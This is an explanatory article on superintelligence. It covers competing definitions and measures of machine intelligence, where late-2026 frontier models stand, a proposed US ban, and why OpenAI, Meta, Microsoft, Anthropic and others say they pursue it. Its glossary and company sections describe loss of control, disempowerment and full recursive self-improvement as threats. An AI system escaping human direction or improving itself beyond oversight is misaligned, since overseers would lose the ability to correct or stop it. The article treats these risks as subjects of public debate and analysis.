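# Superintelligence: the AI companies' goal, the risk, and who would be in charge

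## What superintelligence means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would greatly outperform humans in nearly all intellectual domains, from mathematics and engineering to strategy, persuasion and everyday planning. No existing system meets this definition. Several leading AI companies say they are working toward superintelligence, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress unveiled a bill to ban it. But engineers, philosophers, legislators and executives define the word differently, and some existing systems might already qualify under the loosest definitions.

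### Basic terms

An AI *model* is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers find through *training*. A program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Language models first learn to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. Perplexity measures how well they do this, and lower is better. Developers then train them further on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers. Training produces numbers rather than readable rules, so developers find out what a new model can do mostly by testing it. The most capable models at a given time are called *frontier models*.

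An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. It is usually a model that has access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and can keep working without a person's approval at each step. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the level below superintelligence: AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

*Alignment* means that an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. *Control* is people's ability to direct, correct or stop the system, whether or not it is aligned. Even a perfectly aligned system would be outside human control if nobody could switch it off. Control depends in part on *oversight*, in which people, or tools they trust, check what a system does and judge whether it is right. Oversight in turn depends on *monitorability*, which is how well those people and tools can follow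 the system's reasoning and actions.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to their future. *Disempowerment* is people's loss of influence over that future, which may happen suddenly or so gradually that no single failure marks it. Some developers set themselves a *capability threshold*, a measured level of AI ability that they may not pass until stated safeguards exist. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. It is "full" when no people take part. It might cause an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid, accelerating rise in capability.

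### From Turing to Bostrom

In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, said that a thinking machine might think "more intelligently than we do", in a passage that Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). Turing allowed that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought humans would still feel humbled as a species. In another talk that year, he said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as they do in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

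I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do intellectually. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he added, it could design better ones. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought that somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

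The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider public. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity", a point past which existing ways of predicting human affairs stop working. He thought such intelligence could come from computers, large computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain.

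The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and most later definitions are based partly on his or were written in response to it.

### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes Bostrom's definition, which covers any kind of intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

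He writes of an intellect rather than a computer, so a person whose mind had been sufficiently enhanced by technology would also count, as AISafety.info points out. In current debates, though, the word nearly always means a machine.

By "cognitive performance", Bostrom means the results a system produces. His definition does not require the machine to be conscious, have feelings or really understand anything. A system that reliably produced better proofs, plans and forecasts than people would meet this part of the definition even if nothing inside it resembled human thought.

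The words "of humans" are the vaguest. They could refer to an average adult, the best specialist in each field or large teams, and the choice greatly changes how capable a machine must be to qualify. Good had chosen the cleverest individual. "Greatly exceeds" is also vague, because it requires a wide margin without saying how wide. A machine that equaled the best human expert in every field but surpassed none of them would still have greater breadth than any person. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, say that such a machine would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and what they mean by the word.

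Finally, "virtually all domains of interest" means that a superintelligence must have broad abilities but can have a few gaps. A machine could be bad at judging wine and still qualify, but it probably wouldn't qualify if it couldn't maintain a coherent plan for a month, because so many other activities depend on planning.

Bostrom also distinguishes three ways a mind might outdo a human one: speed, collective size and quality. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and *Collective superintelligence* adds that their joint performance across many general domains must vastly exceed that of any existing cognitive system. *Quality superintelligence* describes the third kind as a mind that is at least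 as fast as a human one and whose thinking is of much higher quality. The usual analogy is that people can do things other animals cannot do at all, however much time the animals have.

Katja Grace's reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, compare the forms of superintelligence using a simple task, finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one would. Collectives do best on tasks that split into pieces, but their members must spend effort communicating. Grace sees no obvious way to define a tenfold increase in quality. In her summary, Bostrom thinks the forms differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can eventually achieve, because each could produce the others.

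### Putting intelligence on a scale

Bostrom's definition has no unit of measurement. Legg and Hutter (2007) had already tried to provide one in *Universal Intelligence*. They argued that an IQ score would not work for machines because it ranks a person against a reference group, whereas machines may differ from one another by many orders of magnitude and the group would change with every advance in technology. They wanted an absolute measure and started from an informal idea of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

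In their setup an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. Anything with goals can take this form, whether the goal is winning at chess or guessing coin tosses. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward that any environment can pay out at 1, so that scores stay finite without an arbitrary rule about how much to discount the future. The intelligence of an agent π is then

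Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. The set E contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while no short program prints a long random string. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

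The weighting builds in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a familiar test question that asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everybody says 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but people regard that answer as perverse because its rule is so much more complicated. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well, on average, across environments weighted this way.

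The score can only be approximated, because no program can compute K for every case. The measure has still been useful for thinking of intelligence as a continuum. At the theoretical top is AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, treat AGI and superintelligence as regions on that continuum. They say they do not use the score literally, and they consider narrowing the tasks to those of present or future human interest. That change seems necessary for comparing machines with people, since a sum dominated by very simple environments could reward skills that nobody needs.

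Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" compare machines with people. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) presents the levels as a grid of performance and generality. Level 0 means no AI. A Level 1 system does somewhat better than an unskilled person, a Level 2 system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a Level 5, or "superhuman", system outperforms all skilled adults. Because the grid scores narrow and general systems separately, a program can be superhuman at one game without ranking as a general system.

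Genewein and colleagues set an even higher bar for superintelligence. They define AGI as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming large, well-organized groups of experts on virtually everything people do. In their example, tens of thousands of experts work together on one problem for ten years, and a superintelligence must reliably do better in a year or less. The experts can use only technology available in 2010. Otherwise the bar would rise with every new tool, and in the extreme case the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

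### Hard cases

A chess engine doesn't meet any of these definitions, however well it plays. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns a very high reward at chess and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter's measure gives chess little weight because it is a fairly complex environment. They observe that Kasparov would still have been formidable if the rules had changed, while Deep Blue would have been useless until engineers reworked it. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, for the same reason.

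A large corporation is harder to classify. An aircraft manufacturer designs machines that no single engineer could, so it exceeds every individual human in at least some domains. It also consists of many smaller intellects, like Bostrom's collective form. It does not qualify under Leo and Pablo's wording, because a collective superintelligence has to outstrip any *current* cognitive system, and existing corporations are current cognitive systems. One better reason to exclude it is that organizations are, as Grace notes, slow compared with their own members. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, one employee responds in the moment, and any intelligence the organization contributed went into procedures written months or years earlier.

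Adding people may also yield less than hoped. A commenter on Grace's notes reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed how science is organized. Another replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Both explanations fit the figures, which are weak evidence because they were the commenter's own and not online. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by using the corporation as the yardstick, so their superintelligence has to outperform a group of about that size.

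A human mind running 1,000 times faster than normal would be what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it captured what mattered. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and consider whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. What he called "strong superhumanity" would require a better mind, not only a faster one.

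The fast human mind also falls short of the DeepMind standard, at least on a crude count of thinking time. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 years of work. The machine has one year to beat them, and a mind running at 1,000 times normal speed would get 1,000 years of thought in that time, a hundredth as much. It would avoid the considerable work of coordinating ten thousand people, but it would also lack their variety of knowledge. So this mind is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but probably not by that of Genewein and colleagues.

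### Where the models of late 2026 stand

Today's frontier models are hard to classify, and how they are classified has practical consequences. Genewein and colleagues judge them already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because progress has been "jagged", with AI far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others.

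Their examples of what AI systems have done are striking, though the work took a great deal of computing. One system ported Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could let a user gain extra privileges, and drafted patches for them. However, these examples were selected because they were successes, and several come from the companies that built the systems. They show what the systems can do at their best, but not how often they fail or how well they perform on average across the range of work that people do.

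Mathematics offers firmer ground, because a proof can be checked by machine. Lean is a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a formal proof. The claims of 2026 differ a good deal in how far that checking has gone:

- Genewein and colleagues describe the proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones, as formalized in Lean.
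- Many, but not all, of the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch have Lean versions. The Next Web (October 2026), in "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released", reports the company's own warning that the results without them could contain errors.
- The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain problems have no fast solution, are in Genewein and colleagues' words only "candidate" refutations.
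- For a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in a version with an outside force acting on the fluid, they speak of a proof and mention no Lean version alongside it.

With a Lean proof, the computer confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture.

These systems fall short of Bostrom's definition because they lack breadth. Original mathematics would once have seemed a sure sign of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter made a similar remark in 2007 about memory and arithmetic, which people had regarded as hallmarks of intelligence until they proved trivial for machines.

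### How usage diverges

The definition now matters legally, because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, with prison terms for violators. Two descriptions of their bill define the term differently. According to the sponsors' summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Under that wording, AGI counts as superintelligence. A prosecutor could argue that some frontier models of 2026 do too, since "a broad range" of tasks is much less than virtually all of them.

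Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted a different definition in its report on the bill's unveiling. That definition uses "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed", and "most domains" instead of a broad range. It is closer to the philosophers' usage but omits Bostrom's "greatly", so a system slightly better than people at slightly more than half of all domains would fit it.

Both wordings contain a second, independent test, under which a system also counts if it has sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This test doesn't depend on breadth, so a narrow system that is extraordinarily good at cyberattacks might meet it while failing at most other things, and a broadly brilliant system might not. That may be sensible for a law about danger, but it makes "superintelligence" refer to a hazard as well as a level of ability.

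President Donald Trump has used the word even more broadly. In an address to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Common Dreams, he announced that he had directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. He said "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Taken literally, the instruction would make the term cover spam filters as well as Bostrom's hypothetical intellect. When Trump said in the same speech that his government would encourage superintelligence, he may have meant AI in general.

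Company executives have used a related term, "the singularity", more loosely than Vinge did. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now "in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Altman has described a gradual transition in which each new capability soon becomes routine, whereas Vinge had in mind a break, perhaps a very quick one. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity had not arrived, because AI systems were not yet setting their own goals or sustaining themselves. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires neither, so a machine that did only what people asked could still be superintelligent.

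### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to compare the intelligence of very different kinds of minds. A columnist for ITWeb, a technology news site, doubts this because intelligence might mean speed, recall, reasoning, understanding or sound judgement in unfamiliar situations, and the word "superintelligence" risks treating these as a single property that engineers can simply increase.

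Psychologists have argued over a version of this question for more than a century. Alfred Binet's 1905 test consisted of 30 short, varied tasks, and David Wechsler later insisted on a profile of separate abilities alongside the overall score. Legg and Hutter, reviewing the field, report that psychologists broadly agree that the standard tests all measure approximately the same thing in people, but still dispute whether that thing is all of intelligence or part of it.

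The objection is stronger for machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single score is informative about them. But Deep Blue shows that a machine can excel at one task and be unable to do others. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges this when it calls AI progress jagged, and Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI would have to match, rather than a single score.

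Bostrom's definition requires only that a machine do better than people at nearly every task, taken one at a time, so it still works if intelligence is not a single quantity. If a machine outscored people on each of a hundred tasks, it would have the higher weighted total no matter how the tasks were weighted. If it won sixty and lost forty, the result would depend on the weights, and there would be no fact about which was more intelligent overall. The frontier models of 2026 are like this second machine, better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which is one reason informed people disagree so sharply about how capable they are.

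The reply doesn't explain what statements such as "a thousand times smarter than a human" mean, which do treat intelligence as an amount. It also leaves open which tasks "virtually all" excludes. A machine that surpassed people at everything except, say, winning their trust would be in a much weaker position than the definition suggests.

The ITWeb columnist also asks whether the intelligence belongs to the model alone or to an arrangement that includes data centers, human evaluators and people who correct the errors. That is a fair question about any claim of superhuman performance. Genewein and colleagues discuss a definition that would answer it, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They decided against it, partly because it might set a much higher bar than their own definition. They also thought it could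 mislead people, because even if humans had no cognitive work left to add, such a machine would still need them to direct it toward results they find worthwhile.

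## Which companies aim at superintelligence, and why they say they do

OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and a smaller company called Safe Superintelligence Inc. have all said they intend to build superintelligence. Anthropic usually writes "powerful AI" instead, but it expects to build much the same thing. Microsoft's version of superintelligence would not meet most of the definitions above.

### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, originally stated AGI as its goal. In its 2018 charter, it worried that AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. The typical trigger for this promise was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years (charter quoted in Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s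 what’s changing*).

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, "Reflections", that OpenAI was starting to aim past AGI at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", as TIME reported. A month earlier he had guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and matter much less, with a long continuation from there to superintelligence. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an interview later in 2025 in which he gave some idea of what he meant by the word. He said that if AI made scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own, that would start to feel like superintelligence. This is a lower standard than Bostrom's, since it concerns only science. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can show that people would never have made a given discovery.

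OpenAI's *Our principles* (April 2026) puts less weight on AGI than the company's charter did and more on spreading the technology widely, and it drops the promise to step aside for a rival. OpenAI says it has become "a much larger force in the world" and will be open about when and why its principles change. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the charter was concerned with long-term risk, while the new document pays attention to jobs, prosperity and political power.

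OpenAI had also changed the mission statement in its tax filings, dropping "safely" from the phrase "safely benefits humanity", which had appeared in the filings for 2022 and 2023, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. OpenAI said the new wording served the same goal, and the company still talks about safety elsewhere. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, objects that the omission will make it harder to hold the company's boards accountable for safety.

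In June 2026 OpenAI set out three goals in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026): an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Altman and Pachocki never use the word superintelligence, and they say that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. But the automated researcher matters more for superintelligence than the other two goals, because recursive self-improvement requires AI systems that do AI research.

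OpenAI began talking about superintelligence again that November. Altman first said that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). Then, on November 30, OpenAI announced that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future. It also called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Altman admitted on X that this was "not a natural position" for him (post reproduced in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

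OpenAI has not renounced the goal, and says in the same statement that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI. The new commitment is broader than the old one because it would apply even if OpenAI had no rivals, but outsiders would find it harder to tell when the company had broken it. The 2018 promise included a rough trigger and a specific action, while the technology blog Tech Trenches points out that the 2026 statement has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

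### Meta

In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. He hired Alexandr Wang to lead it. Wang's data-labeling company, Scale AI, had just made a $14.3 billion deal with Meta. Zuckerberg told employees that he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg goes all-in on AI*.

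He stated the goal publicly that July in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" because Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly. He said Meta would give everyone a superintelligence of their own. He claimed that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a dole.

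Zuckerberg has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, but the products he describes are often much more modest. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he mentions an agent that watches his sleep, plans recipes for baking with his daughter and orders the ingredients. An AI could do these things without exceeding human ability, though it might need to exceed it to invent treatments for rare diseases, which he also expects. Meta differs from OpenAI mainly over who should direct the AI, and OpenAI's plan for a personal AGI narrows even that difference.

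On November 22, 2026, Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving", after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out Wang's reasoning. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model began solving the hardest problems in the AIME, a mathematics contest for high school students. Wang thinks those problems demand more raw intelligence than most people's daily work. Models still lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical skill, and two years of progress on those produced strong coding, cyberattack and agent abilities. Wang argues that if AI can help to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which may be the hardest intellectual problem people have ever set themselves,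 then the remaining gaps in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes his further claim that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis. By this reasoning, AI could soon automate that research and improve itself.

Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Wang wrote. Even if it is correct, it is limited evidence for Wang's view, because a mathematician took part and mathematics needs no laboratory. In biology or engineering, know-how and experiments may be most of the work, and a brilliant designer does not make a clinical trial run faster. Wang's view does have some support from the last two years, when models quickly gained practical skills once they could reason well.

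Wang did not welcome the prospect. He found it hard to imagine people controlling fully unconstrained self-improvement, or a machine a thousand times smarter than humans in every field. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also criticized "lazy" thinking in the industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to his followers that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so, Common Dreams reported.

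In a follow-up post, Wang cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and Zuckerberg's call for AI companies to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people. That call would limit recursive self-improvement less than it seems to, because if a company's total computing power grows tenfold, the amount available for self-improvement can grow tenfold too, even if its share stays small. In his August essay, Zuckerberg also says that any company that withholds substantial computing power from recursive self-improvement "will inherently fall behind", and that Meta should therefore allocate enough to stay competitive.

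### Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Microsoft came late to the goal because its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). After the two companies revised the agreement, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025.

Microsoft's aim is "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that work on particular problems, mostly within one domain, with real restrictions on their autonomy. Its main example is medical diagnosis. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85 percent of the case challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solve about 20 percent at most. The system was tested on written cases, not on patients.

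This target is different because a system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis and did nothing else would be narrow, like AlphaFold, which Genewein and colleagues exclude from superintelligence for that reason. Suleyman calls the more familiar idea of a machine that improves itself, sets its own objectives and operates outside human control "the anti-goal", according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026). But he also wants an AI companion that helps anyone to learn, act and be productive, which would need broad abilities.

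Safe Superintelligence Inc. has the simplest goal of the group. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024, and its website says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its reported funding is $8 billion (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). It intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Because it has nothing else to sell, it avoids the pressure of product launches, but it would have little reason to exist if it concluded that nobody can build superintelligence safely.

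### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes of "powerful AI" in his essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", and he has predicted that AI will be better than people at almost everything by 2027. Such a system would nearly meet Bostrom's definition, which also requires it to outperform people by a wide margin. So readers can infer little from the different term about how capable a system Anthropic expects. Amodei does want a law to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, one fast route to much more capable systems.

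Google DeepMind's researchers study superintelligence in detail, as the previous section showed, but publishing a paper on what might follow AGI does not commit the company to building superintelligence. The company's published scales, its levels and its taxonomy of cognitive abilities, measure progress toward AGI.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, the maker of the Grok models, posted that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" on the day of Wang's warning, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. A day earlier he had credited the Riemann proof to superintelligence. One unconfirmed proof in one field would not meet any of the broad definitions of superintelligence.

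### The dates they give

The executives' forecasts span several years, partly because they are forecasting different things.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2025 | By 2030, models that do things people cannot (Quiroz-Gutierrez) |
| Amodei | By 2025 | By 2027, AI better than people at almost everything (Quiroz-Gutierrez) |
| Altman and Pachocki | June 2026 | By March 2028, AI doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff (Altman and Pachocki) |
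| Zuckerberg | August 2026 | In the next few years, superintelligence in people's hands (Meta) |
| Wang | November 2026 | Superintelligence "arriving", with the next year decisive (TheWrap) |
| Musk | November 2026 | Superintelligence already here (Mint) |

Suleyman has made a forecast that outsiders can check more easily. In February 2026, he said that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and others who work at a computer. That period ends in August 2027 at the latest. Faster, Please!'s *AI’s superintelligence gamble* quotes the forecast and criticizes it for leaving unclear whether AI would be able to do the work or businesses would actually be using it to do so.

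Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that there was "no way in hell" superintelligence would arrive within two years. He doubted that developers could reach it by making language models larger. Altman has also sometimes played down expectations. In January 2025, two weeks after "Reflections", he tried to quash online rumors that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

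### The case for building it

The companies' reasons, put together, make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would bring very large benefits.
2. Someone will build it whether or not any one company does.
3. The outcome will be safer if a careful company is in the lead.
4. Therefore a careful company should build it.

Amodei comes closest to stating the whole argument. Zuckerberg accepts its first two steps but has a different idea of what makes the outcome safe.

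The companies list benefits such as cures for diseases, cheap clean energy, faster science and a personal tutor for every student. They argue mostly from history. Suleyman points out that life expectancy has risen from 30 to 75 in 250 years, and credits human intelligence and the technology it produced. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because there was never a risk of electricity escaping human control. The past benefits of technology also do not show that the benefits of AI require a superintelligence.

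Microsoft's Suleyman thinks limited, domain-specific systems could deliver "almost all the benefits" while avoiding the most extreme risks. If he is right, the large benefits are a reason to build those systems, but only a weak reason for the other companies to build more general ones. He may be wrong, since a discovery often depends on ideas from several fields, but nobody has shown how much of the benefit requires a general system. Fithian wants society to adapt to existing AI before anyone trains new frontier models.

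### Would someone build it anyway?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Zuckerberg says that rivals copy innovations within months and that a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. He warns that delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk.

Critics of the argument about China think it could produce the race it describes, which they compare to the nuclear arms race, according to Common Dreams. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, said that China also worries about existential risk and that giving up early on international policy was "a loser attitude". Fithian wants the United States to stop training frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. Neither shows that China would agree. But Amodei and OpenAI also favor international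 coordination, and Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. If such coordination could work, it is hard to maintain that nothing can change the timing of superintelligence.

The argument also tends to conflate the claim that somebody will eventually build superintelligence with the claim that they would build it just as soon if a leading company withdrew. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. If Zuckerberg is right that rivals copy everything within months, each advance by a careful company soon helps the careless ones too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". A delay of even a year or two might be worth a lot if safety researchers used it well, though the companies would reply that a less careful rival might benefit more from it.

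AI companies showed in 2026 that they can hold back for a while. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Meta delayed Muse. These pauses lasted weeks or months, so they are weak evidence about whether a longer stop is possible. OpenAI also complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told WIRED that competition could make safety harder to prioritize, according to Singh.

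### Does a careful leader help?

Amodei justifies Anthropic's existence with what he calls the "Race to the Top", by which he means getting competitors to copy good practices, not building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and publishes its methods, some candidates join because of it and tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure. He argues that Anthropic can therefore make AI safer across the industry than it would have been without the company.

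The mechanism is plausible, and Amodei has a recent example. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps across the industry. But the evidence about recruits is his own recollection, and nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. There is also evidence against the mechanism, because OpenAI abandoned its promise to step aside during the years when Anthropic was setting its example. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he offers no way to measure which effect is stronger.

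Another difficulty is that nearly every company thinks its own approach is better. Zuckerberg writes that if rival companies lead, large institutions will gain power at the expense of individuals. Suleyman has warned that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). If five companies each decide that the world will be safer with them in front, they will race each other, even if all five are sincere.

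Zuckerberg says he cannot see why people who expect AI to destroy most jobs and leave humans largely irrelevant would hurry to create it. Amodei replies that the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so it is not a fixed probability. Zuckerberg would rely on a balance of power among many people and systems rather than have any company, even a careful one, get far ahead. Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, says this position presents a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta, since governments could also regulate risky uses, require audits or make companies liable for harm.

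The case for a careful leader depends on that leader being willing to stop. Amodei says that if Anthropic concluded it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", and OpenAI now says much the same. Neither company specifies what evidence would be enough to make it stop. By the time it had that evidence, a company might also have investors, staff and customers who want it to continue, and OpenAI's 2018 promise did not last as the company grew.

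### Is the talk of danger marketing?

Some critics think the warnings are advertising, since calling a product powerful enough to end the world can make people want to buy it. Tech Trenches traces the pattern to 2019, when OpenAI declared its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. Its main example is Anthropic in 2026. Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and eleven days later Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, though outsiders cannot confirm the original date.

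The author admits that he cannot prove anyone planned the timing. The coincidences are also less striking than they look, because almost any date Amodei chose would have looked suspicious. According to the author, Anthropic released models on September 22 and November 9, published its prospectus on October 26 and listed its shares on November 19. Of the 80 days from Amodei's first essay to his second, 69 fall within eleven days of at least one of those events.

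The prospectus is better evidence, and it suggests that the delay was real. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed training a new model for more than a month, and listed the delay among the risks to its business. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has written that it held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by his own estimate, probably lost much of a lead of several months.

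Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A company that wanted only publicity would be taking a considerable risk by giving legislators reasons to restrict its work. A warning can be sincere and still help sales, so evidence that it was good for business does not show that it was false.

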